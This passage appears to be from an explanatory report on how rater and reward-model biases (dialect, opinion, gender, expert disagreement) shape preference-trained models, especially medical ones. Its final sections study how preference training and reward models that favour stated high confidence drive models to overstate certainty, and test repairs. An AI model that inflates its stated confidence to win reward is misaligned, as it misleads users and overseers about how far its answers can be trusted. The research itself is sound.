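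All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after the conversion to African American Language, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell by four percentage points, from about 78%. One reward model compared two replies to the question "Can you help me interpret my blood test results?" When both were in mainstream English, it preferred the reply that warned of its limits and recommended a health professional. It preferred the reply that eagerly offered to review the results when both were in African American Language. If a clinic used that reward model to train a language model, wording changes with no medical meaning could affect which advice training rewarded.

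The models also generally gave the converted answers lower scores, even when the question was in African American Language. Awkward text may explain part of this gap, since readers in an earlier study rated the output of one conversion step only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs written by people, six models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine favoured African American Language. Those texts came mostly from social media and had no question attached, so they are a poor match for the reward models' usual input. The loss of accuracy is the firmer finding, although it also depends on the converted text.

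Mire and colleagues show that African American Language is scarce in the preference data behind these reward models, and suggest that this partly explains the models' bias against the dialect. They did not test this by retraining a reward model with more of the dialect. More data from its speakers might not make a model reply in the dialect, and some speakers may not want it to. One study they cite found that speakers trusted a chatbot less when it used African American Language than when it used standard English.

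Dialect gaps can open during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference training begins. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared general-purpose models before SFT, after SFT and after preference training. The models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and tried to name the secret word. The base model Mistral 7B got about 8% right in each dialect. One version of SFT raised its accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian, and a second version raised it by 36, 28 and 20 points respectively.

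SFT improved these scores for speakers of all three dialects, but most for Americans. Preference training then changed the scores far less, although it significantly improved the result for American English in one model. A clinic that found a similar gap in its own model would do better to check the example answers it used for SFT before looking at its raters.

### Opinions

A pool could pass on its members' opinions as well as their dialect. Ryan and colleagues compared models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 matched Nigerian opinion better than American opinion by 2.5 percentage points, but the finished chat version matched American opinion better by 3.5 points. American opinion's lead over Jordanian opinion grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and its lead over Chinese opinion grew from 1.4 to 3.1. The gaps between American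 opinion and German or Australian opinion did not change significantly. Three other chat models moved in similar directions.

The study can't show whether American raters are to blame. Meta did not release the version of Llama 2 Chat trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects of that stage from those of preference training. The other three models learned from GPT-4's preferences, not people's. A model used in place of human raters can also favour a narrow range of views, which matters for the many specialised models trained on AI labels.

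In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) looked for opinions in the reward models themselves. Yang used seven open reward models to score each possible answer to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Yang then converted the scores to probabilities to compare each model's distribution of answers with the actual answers of 60 groups of Americans, defined by features such as income, religion and party.

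The seven models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but ranking the groups by how closely each model matched them tended to give the same order. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, and it reached 0.91 for groups defined by income. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less education. This would be surprising if the models had simply absorbed the views of technology workers in California.

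The shared ranking might come from similar preference data or from values inherited from the base models. It could also be partly an effect of the method. A reward model that scores all the options about equally has a nearly flat spread of opinion, which will most resemble the spread in the most divided groups. People with more extreme political views were among the worst-matched groups, which fits this explanation. Yang did not vary the raters behind any of the models, so the results show the models' leanings but not whether they came from the feedback pool.

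Yang also tried to correct the mismatch with prompts, such as telling the reward model to answer as a woman would. Three ways of prompting had very small effects, and most models matched a group no better with the prompt than without it. A developer who discovers that the feedback pool was too narrow probably can't correct the reward model by prompting it.

### From the reward model to the output

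A bias in the reward model doesn't always reach the language model. Ryan and colleagues found a clear example in Starling, a general-purpose chat model whose reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its overall ranking closely matched American opinion in Gallup polls, with correlations of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll.

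Starling's own ranking of countries, measured by the probabilities it gave to the same answers, was much like that of its base model, Mistral, and unlike the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these rarely came up during preference training, so the reward model had no chance to influence the answers. If so, the training questions determine which of a reward model's biases reach the trained model.

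Where the training questions do bring out a bias, the effect can be large. The clearest demonstration comes from video generators rather than language models. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced gender bias from preference data to reward models and then to finished videos, using 42 everyday activities such as baking, reading and fishing.

When annotators compared an image of a man with one of a woman, they tended to favour the man for 18 of the 26 activities with enough data in the HPDv2 preference dataset, but the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. Cai and colleagues measured the gender preference of reward models based on these datasets as the average score for images of men minus the average for images of women, in standard deviations. They then trained a video generator against each reward model and prompted it for videos of "a person" of a given ethnicity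 doing each activity.

They also built two reward models of their own from about three million pairs that differed in the person's gender. For one model, they marked the man as preferred in every pair, and for the other they marked the woman.

| Reward model | Preference labels | Lean towards men | Men in the videos after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.0 | Mostly favour men (HPDv2) | +0.60 | 96% |
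| PickScore | Slightly favour women (Pick-a-Pic) | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | Not public | −0.10 | 61% |
| Built to prefer men | Always favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | Always favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

Before this training, about 90% of the people in the generator's videos were men. The last two rows are the best evidence that labels can cause such a change, because the two reward models used the same images with opposite gender labels. One worsened the existing imbalance and the other greatly reduced it. So biased labels can partly correct a bias from an earlier stage, and neutral labels would have left the imbalance about the same.

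A reward model's lean poorly predicts how much training with it changes the videos. HPSv2.1 leaned only slightly towards women, yet training with it shifted the videos further than training with the reward model built to prefer women. PickScore's lean was almost the same as CLIP's, the image-and-text model from which the first three reward models were built. CLIP leaned slightly towards women (−0.07) before it had any preference data, so Pick-a-Pic's annotators can have added very little to the lean. Training with PickScore still reduced the share of men by about 21 points. The original model's leanings, or some other feature that PickScore rewards, may account for the rest of that drop.

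The results for ethnicity don't clearly show that bias in the labels reached the model's output. Annotators in both datasets chose images of White people most often, but the generator already showed mostly White people before training when the prompt did not mention ethnicity. The chance that two of its videos showed people of different ethnic groups was about 14% before training and between 10% and 15% afterwards. A separate score for over-representation of White people fell after training with two of the three public reward models. That fall may not be real, because some published values are lower than the stated formula allows, and the baseline seems to have changed with the number of ethnic groups that appeared.

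Cai and colleagues used other models to identify gender and ethnicity in the videos, and these agreed well with human annotators, especially on gender. Applying the results to text is a larger difficulty. Gender appears in almost every video of a person, so the reward model's bias can influence training on nearly every example. A bias about the treatment of elderly patients, for example, would be relevant to only some of a clinic's questions.

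### Medical, legal and financial models

None of these experiments varied the feedback pool of a medical, legal or financial model. The closest evidence is the agreement rates in the *ClinAlign* project, which suggest that replacing ordinary users with physicians would change more than a third of the labels. Those rates don't measure how much of that change would appear in a trained model's answers.

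Rater bias may affect a specialised model more than a general-purpose one. The specialised model's training questions all come from one field, so a rater's bias about that field has many chances to influence the reward. The pool of raters is also likely to be too small for a single doctor's habits to average out. Correctness labels, however, leave much less room for raters' own preferences to affect the result.

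A clinic could test this directly with Ali and colleagues' design. It would train one copy of its model on ratings from, for example, hospital doctors and another on the same number of ratings from general practitioners, then ask both groups to judge both models without knowing which was which. A small trial need not be expensive. Ali and colleagues paid their 1,095 participants about $6,000 in total, and although doctors charge more, the comparisons by ethnicity needed fewer than 700 ratings from each group.

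## Do expert raters remove the bias?

A clinic worried about its raters could hire specialists instead. A patient reading two replies about warfarin and ibuprofen can judge which is kinder, but a pharmacist can also tell which is dangerous. Lay raters miss many such errors, as the crowdworkers did in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

An expert's choices can also carry more information. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes two clinicians who reject an AI system's suggestion to start a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor. An experienced internist refuses because the patient's potassium is high, while a nurse practitioner two years out of training refuses because he has never started anyone on this type of drug. Only the internist's refusal is evidence that the suggestion was wrong for the patient.

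A direct test of whether expert raters remove the bias would be to train one model on experts' choices and another on lay people's, then count each model's errors. Agreement among experts is less direct evidence. If the labels depend on which expert the clinic hired, the model will learn that expert's bias. The physicians in the *ClinAlign* project often disagreed.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

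In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among three psychiatrists. The researchers wrote 90 messages that a person with a mental health problem might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four general-purpose models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, giving 360 answers.

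The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scoring guide, rating practice examples and discussing where their ratings differed. Each then scored all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written each one. They rated each answer on eight factors from 1 to 5, with 5 always the best.

Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and random error. A value below 0.40 is poor by a common rule of thumb.

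| Factor | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the average of three | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
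| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

No factor came close to 0.40 for a single rater. Correctness, where expert knowledge should count most, reached only 0.204.

Averaging several raters helps. If one rater's reliability is ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

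kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For boundaries and disclaimers, it would take 16 psychiatrists to reach 0.60, which is good by the same rule of thumb. For active listening, it would take four.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some topics than on others. For answers to messages about suicidal thoughts, their scores lay on average 0.598 points from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested topics, although answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations had a slightly higher figure, 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only about a seventh of a point, but it means the labels are less reliable where a clinic most needs them to be, because a bad answer could lead to a death.

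The reliability figures probably understate how well the raters would agree in preference training. Most of the answers were good, and when answers differ little in quality, even small disagreements account for most of the variation in scores. The measure also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, but preference training needs only the rater's choice between two answers. A psychiatrist who scores every answer one point lower than a colleague would still make the same choices.

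Strictness doesn't explain all the differences between the raters, though. Psychiatrist C gave the lowest scores for boundaries and empathy but the highest for both harm factors, so C and A would sometimes choose differently between a safe answer and a warm one. C also gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries, so those scores provide almost no information about which answers C thought were better.

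### Why the psychiatrists disagreed

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the scoring and found three different outlooks. Psychiatrist A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed harmless answers even if they offered little help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure because the person might close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances, pointing out that a model can't determine how isolated a user is or what care is available to them.

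Rater C's outlook explains the scores for boundaries. Because the model has so little information about the user, C gave a high score only if the answer stated explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied with answers that suggested professional help and were not presented as therapy.

If psychiatrist A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3, which in the scoring guide means a partial disclaimer with slightly over-directive advice. Neither psychiatrist thinks that describes the answer, so training a model on the average would teach it a standard that neither of them holds. More raters would make the average more stable but would not make it match anyone's view.

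Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging expert ratings is a policy choice, not a neutral statistical step. They also doubt that longer training sessions would bring the raters to agree, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position. An average can still be a reasonable compromise on a matter of degree, such as how warm an answer should be, but it makes less sense for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model should say that it is an AI.

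Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring guide. A score of 4 for boundaries requires a clear statement of the model's role, which is close to C's rule. A score of 2 is for an answer that lacks a disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. The guide has no obvious score for an answer that lacks a disclaimer but doesn't overstep. All three psychiatrists could probably have agreed on whether an answer said it came from an AI, leaving only the question of how much that matters. This illustrates why Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into separate questions.

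C apparently found the answers safer than A and B did, but less adequate. Jafari and colleagues interpret C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others did, but in their guide a score of 5 means no foreseeable harm.

The study is small. All three raters trained in the United States, and they judged single replies without the history a psychiatrist would normally have. Each rater scored each answer only once, so some of the apparent disagreement could come from individual raters being inconsistent. Nobody trained a model on the scores, so their effect on a model's answers is unknown. Savage and colleagues had one physician label their triage messages. A clinic that also relied on one expert would not see this kind of disagreement, but its model could still learn that expert's outlook.

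### Which raters notice bias

Doctors may also be poor at spotting some biases in medical answers. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked 11 physicians, nine health equity specialists (who study unfair differences in health between groups of people) and 786 American consumers to rate answers from Med-PaLM 2, an old medical model from Google. They looked for six kinds of bias, including stereotypes, information that is wrong for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced question.

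| Questions | Physicians reported bias | Health-equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,061 ordinary medical questions | 6.9% | 3.0% | not asked |
| Questions written to provoke biased answers | 14.1% | 12.6% | not asked |
| Mixed set of 240, counting every rating | 7.8% | 22.0% | not given |
| Mixed set of 240, by majority vote | under 2% | 8% | 21% |

The equity experts reported bias nearly three times as often as the physicians on the mixed set. The physicians reported it more often on ordinary questions, and the two groups reported it about equally often on provocative ones. So neither kind of expert is simply more sensitive to bias. Consumers reported the most bias, perhaps because they brought a wider range of experience or were cautious about questions they could not judge. The study had no correct answers to compare the ratings against, so it can't show which group was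 right.

Raters within each group also agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Based on the reliability scores that Pfohl and colleagues give, two physicians agreed on whether an answer was biased about 87% of the time. Two people who each flagged 7.8% of answers at random would agree 86% of the time, because both would usually say "no bias". Two equity experts agreed about 70% of the time, compared with about 66% expected by chance. Two physicians rarely flagged the same answer, which is also why so few answers were flagged by a majority of physicians.

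In one example, Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness. Five physicians and five equity experts rated the answer, and only one in each group reported bias. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended race-adjusted formulas for kidney function over newer formulas without the adjustment. The raters were asked to look for bias, not factual errors, and may have been tired, but a clinic would expect its experts to catch these errors.

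The results were more encouraging when raters compared two answers, as they do in preference training. When raters saw a difference in bias between Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor on the provocative questions, physicians favoured Med-PaLM 2 in about 75% of cases and equity experts in 88%. But physicians saw a difference in only 16% of comparisons, compared with 36% for equity experts.

The groups differed most over answers written by doctors. Equity experts judged Med-PaLM 2's answer less biased than a physician's answer to the same question in 41% of cases, mainly because it took more kinds of patient into account. Physician raters made the same judgement in 9% of cases. If a clinic used doctors' own replies as the preferred answers in training, it would teach the model to consider too few kinds of patient, and most doctors wouldn't notice.

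### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some labels may not reflect the rater's views at all, even when the rater is an expert. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF often treats a response as a preference when the rater has none. They sort responses by how much signal each carries. A non-attitude carries none, because the rater has no view and answers only to complete the task. A constructed preference carries a partial signal, because the rater forms a view on the spot and might form a different one if the wording changed. A genuine preference carries a strong signal and stays much the same over time and across wordings. They class misread tasks and similar failures separately, as measurement artefacts.

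Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which someone had given the same answer to the same message scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They selected only cases with conflicting scores, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

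They also measured inconsistency in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, they computed

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores on the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

Each random set has as many scores as the theme. If a rater's scores on privacy have a variance of 300 and the random sets have an average variance of 400, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as they do across unrelated requests.

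Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of settled views, but it is an imperfect sign because requests on one theme differ in how harmful they are. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones gets a higher ratio than one who scores them all close to 100. This may partly explain why the more consistent half of the raters scored the requests as more harmful, by an average of 13 points.

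The paper's best-known figure is that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority label (harmful or not) for 18.6% of requests, but its appendix supports a figure of about 11%. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine the two counts.

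Even 11% would matter to a clinic, but removing the less consistent raters also removes the more lenient ones, and nobody has checked whether the resulting stricter labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether such screening improves a reward model. Their raters were members of the general public, whose views on harm may be less settled than a pharmacist's views on drug interactions.

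Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in raters' inconsistency, so a clinic can't use them to select consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8% of the items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% of the pairs in a project like *ClinAlign* would cost about $750 and would show how often physicians make the same choice when they see a pair again later, which Jafari and colleagues could not measure.

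### Giving biased judgements less weight

Developers could reduce the influence of individual judgements that look unreliable instead of removing raters. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this for cognitive biases (common errors of reasoning) in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. One of their examples is a doctor who sees asthma in a patient's notes, holds on to that diagnosis and overlooks signs of heart failure.

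They add a weight w to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w × (r(A) − r(B))), where w = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets how high D must be to reduce the weight substantially, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. At the start of training, the second choice therefore has about a twentieth of the first's influence on the reward model. Horter and colleagues call the weight β, but it is unrelated to the β that keeps a trained model close to its reference model.

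The researchers tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. Each preference pair contained the least biased option and the most biased one, and they marked the biased option as preferred in a set share of pairs. They then trained Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, with reinforcement learning. Without this training, the model chose the right answer 42.4% of the time.

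| Biased labels for each correct one | Right answers with a fixed weight | Right answers with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When 75% of the labels were biased, training with a fixed weight produced a model that was wrong 98% of the time, the amplification that the exact solution predicts. Adjusting the weights reversed this, even though most of the labels were still wrong.

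The gains depended on whether the judging model could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases that it identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed weight. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most one point higher. The team also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong, so the method needs some correct answers in advance.

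The biased labels were simulated, with no human raters involved, and each followed a textbook error with a known right answer. A doctor's fixation on asthma might fit this pattern, but psychiatrist C's insistence on a disclaimer does not. A judge that treated it as a bias would be favouring one psychiatrist's opinion over another's.

### Separating competence from preference

Horter's method would probably miss the nurse practitioner's avoidance of an unfamiliar drug, because it is not an error of reasoning. Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude propose modelling each clinician's competence separately from the preferences in the data. Their data would come from clinicians' everyday decisions to accept, change or reject an AI system's recommendations.

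Clinicians may override a recommendation because they have information about the patient that the system lacks, disagree with the recommendation, lack time, have to follow a local rule, or lack the skill to carry it out. Only disagreement should directly change the reward model. But the system doesn't observe the reason, so it has to infer it from patterns in each clinician's decisions.

Singh and colleagues show what could go wrong with an example of 50 clinicians, 35 of whom override the advice to start an SGLT2 inhibitor because they are unsure how to manage it. An ordinary reward model would learn that the advice is bad, and the system would stop giving it. They call this suppression bias. Their remedy is a weight that rises with competence κ, a number from 0 to 1:

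weight = β₀ + β₁ × κ

Suppose β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 0.9, and that the 35 clinicians who override the advice have a competence of 0.2 while the 15 who accept it have a competence of 0.9. Their weights are then 0.28 and 0.91. The overrides add up to 9.8 and the acceptances to 13.65, so acceptance gets 58% of the weighted vote, although 70% of the clinicians rejected the advice.

κ is difficult to estimate. The method holds the reward model fixed and rates clinicians as more competent the better the model predicts their decisions. It then refits the model with the new weights and repeats both steps. This is circular, because if the first reward model has learned from the majority that the drug is a bad idea, the clinicians who avoid it will look competent. Singh and colleagues would guard against this by checking the result against what later happened to patients, and starting again if the actions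 the model ranked highest went with worse outcomes. But this check can mislead, because sicker patients may get different treatment and do worse whatever the clinician decides.

They also warn that if the most competent clinicians share a bias, giving them more weight amplifies it. Once the system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, so the system never receives the data that might correct the mistake. The framework has no published results yet. It would also do little about the disagreement among the three psychiatrists, which did not come from a lack of skill.

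### AI raters in place of physicians

Many developers avoid the problem of choosing experts by using a language model as the rater. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*. They specialised Baichuan2 7B, a Chinese general-purpose model, using SFT on medical conversations and exam questions. They had GPT-4 label 4,000 pairs of possible doctor's replies in three ways, then used DPO to train a separate copy of the specialised model on each set of labels.

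In the first version, GPT-4 picked the better reply. In the second, it scored replies against rules that experts had drawn from a flowchart of a medical consultation. In the third, it wrote its own plan for each conversation and picked the reply that fitted the plan better. If neither reply fitted the plan, it wrote a new one.

The trained models then questioned simulated patients in 72 cases, with at most five exchanges each. The researchers checked by hand how many of the important symptoms each model uncovered, how many of the necessary tests it recommended and how many diagnoses it got right.

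| Training | Symptoms found | Tests recommended | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
| DPO, GPT-4 picks the reply | 6.6% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| DPO, experts' rules | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| DPO, GPT-4 plans the conversation | 32.1% | 58.6% | 67.5% |

Training on GPT-4's choices produced a model that recommended more tests but asked about fewer symptoms, which is poor practice for a doctor. The same thing happened with a second base model, Qwen 7B, though the share of symptoms it found fell only slightly, from 15.9% to 14.5%. Huatuo-II, an existing medical model whose developers reported that its preferences were close to GPT-4's, also found few symptoms.

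Dou and colleagues start from the view that GPT-4's preferences differ markedly from physicians', but their evidence is indirect. The drop in the number of symptoms found suggests a difference, but they did not train a model on physicians' own choices between the same replies. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may judge differently.

The better results came from telling GPT-4 what a good consultation involves, through either experts' rules or a plan. GPT-4.1 also judged well when Geng and colleagues gave it a checklist. A clinic might therefore make better use of its experts by having them write and check the criteria than by having them pick the preferred reply thousands of times. But some of the third version's advantage may come from the new replies GPT-4 wrote, which gave the model better examples as well as better labels.

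## Does preference training make models overconfident?

When a pharmacist compares two replies about taking warfarin with ibuprofen and picks the more cautious one, the label records which reply is better but not how confident the model should be in it. Preference training can therefore distort a model's confidence even when every label is correct, and raters who prefer assertive wording may distort it further.

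Preference training can raise a model's computed confidence, the probability it gives to its answer, by moving probability towards one answer. Researchers call this sharpening. Training can also raise verbalised confidence, such as "I am 90% sure", if answers that state high confidence earn higher rewards.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, trace the early evidence to three works on general-purpose models. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) found that confidence computed from a model's probabilities was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence fully trained models stated in words was often better calibrated than their probabilities. That suggested asking the model how sure it was, but later studies found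 that its answers tend to be overconfident too.

### How correct labels can sharpen probabilities

Suppose the clinic's model cannot distinguish between certain questions about pairs of drugs. The right answer is "unsafe" for 70% of these questions and "safe" for the rest. Before preference training, the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 70% on each of them, so it is perfectly calibrated on these questions. All the training labels are correct.

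SFT on the right answers leaves the probability of "unsafe" at 70%, because that value makes the training answers most likely. In DPO, "unsafe" is the chosen answer in 70% of the pairs, which gives a reward gap of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives "unsafe" an average reward of 0.7 and "safe" 0.3, a gap of 0.4. For both methods, the exact solution multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by exp(gap / β).

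| Training | Probability of "unsafe", β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (does not use β) | 70% | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 point for a right answer | 84% | 99% |
| DPO | 93% | over 99.9% |

If the model always picks its likelier answer, it is right 70% of the time in every row, so all the added confidence is overconfidence. Reward is highest when the model gives the likelier answer every time, whereas the SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes this argument in general terms and concludes that overconfidence follows from the training objective.

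As with the earlier examples, real training may stop well short of the optimum. The calculation also doesn't cover the confidence a model states in words, since a model can write "60% sure" next to an answer it assigns a probability of 99%.

### Reward models that favour high confidence scores

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of verbalised confidence. It first compares two general-purpose models before and after preference training: a version of Llama 3 8B trained with PPO, and Tulu 2 7B, an open chat model trained with DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice common-sense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards.

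To find out why, the researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer, using random numbers from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. They tested a reward model built for PPO and the DPO version of Tulu 2, whose rewards they calculated from its probabilities using DPO's formula.

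When given two copies of the same answer, one with a high score and one with a low score, both models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one of its original pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

The reward models may have extended a preference for assertive wording to numerical scores, or inherited this bias from their base models. Leng and colleagues did not test either explanation. The bias probably didn't come from raters who saw such scores, because preference data rarely contain them.

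### What training on that reward does

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, starting from SFT versions and using about 20,000 prompts. They measured the calibration of verbalised confidence on six tests. Ordinary PPO did less harm than the reward models' bias would suggest. The team concludes that PPO made calibration worse, but Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons (six tests, with and without step-by-step reasoning). Mistral's ECE rose on five of the six tests when the model answered directly, though never by more than 0.02.

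Part of the reason is that PPO also made the models more accurate. On the commonsense questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% while its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.208 to 0.173. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence rose from about 92.6% to 93.7%, a smaller increase than in accuracy.

A second reason is that none of the prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias towards high scores had no scores to act on. The researchers also ran PPO with the same reward model after adding a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They included this version as a control for their fixes, but it is also the best test of whether the bias carries over to the trained model. The table gives results for Llama answering directly. The professional exams cover law, medicine, accounting and psychology.

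| Training | Commonsense: ECE | AUROC | Professional exams: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.431 | 0.518 |
| PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.408 | 0.494 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.495 | 0.498 |
| The same, with a retrained reward model | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.385 | 0.493 |
| The same, with an adjusted reward | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.332 | 0.526 |

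When prompts asked for confidence and the reward model was left unchanged, ECE rose and AUROC fell almost to 0.5. On school maths problems answered without any working, the model got 10.46% right, with an ECE of 0.8954 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model with that accuracy that stated full confidence in every answer would have exactly these values, since the gap between 100% confidence and 10.46% accuracy is 0.8954. The SFT model was already badly overconfident on this test, so the reward could make it only slightly more overconfident.

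The reward model's bias therefore passes to the language model, provided that the training prompts bring it out. The same condition seemed to apply to Starling's opinions about countries.

### Two repairs that need no answer key

The first repair retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues made four versions of each preference pair, with a high and a low score on both the chosen and the rejected answer. For chosen answer c and rejected answer d, the loss is

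loss = −log σ( r(c, high) − r(c, low) ) − log σ( r(d, low) − r(d, high) )

Overconfidence falls when the reward model gives higher rewards for high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one. Each comparison uses two copies of the same text, so the model can learn only from the difference in confidence scores. Planting a single error in the rejected answer likewise limits the comparison to one difference.

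The second repair leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses it. The program removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward r for the text alone, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards. With confidence on a scale from 0 to 1,

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the average reward is 0.4. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, the reward for a good answer rises from 1.0 to 1.48, while the reward for a poor answer falls from −0.2 to −0.68. At a confidence of 0.1, the good answer would get 0.52 and the poor one 0.28. High confidence therefore raises the reward for good answers and lowers it for poor ones.

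The formula simplifies to

adjusted reward = average + 2 × confidence × (r − average)

In this form, the stated confidence works like the size of a bet that the answer is better than average. The weakness is that the adjusted reward is linear in confidence, so a model trained to the optimum would state either the highest or the lowest possible confidence, never a value in between such as 60%. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of earning 1.0 and a 40% chance of earning −0.2. Its expected reward is 0.52, just above average. Stating 60% confidence would earn 0.54 on average, but stating 100% would earn 0.64.

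In practice, training did not go that far, and both repairs lowered ECE. The adjusted reward did best on the commonsense questions, where ECE fell to 0.046. The models became less confident overall, but AUROC stayed about where it was after SFT, so their confidence was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the professional exams, Llama with the adjusted reward was right 48% of the time. If all its calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 81%. Scores on two tests of general conversation and problem-solving stayed close to those after ordinary PPO.

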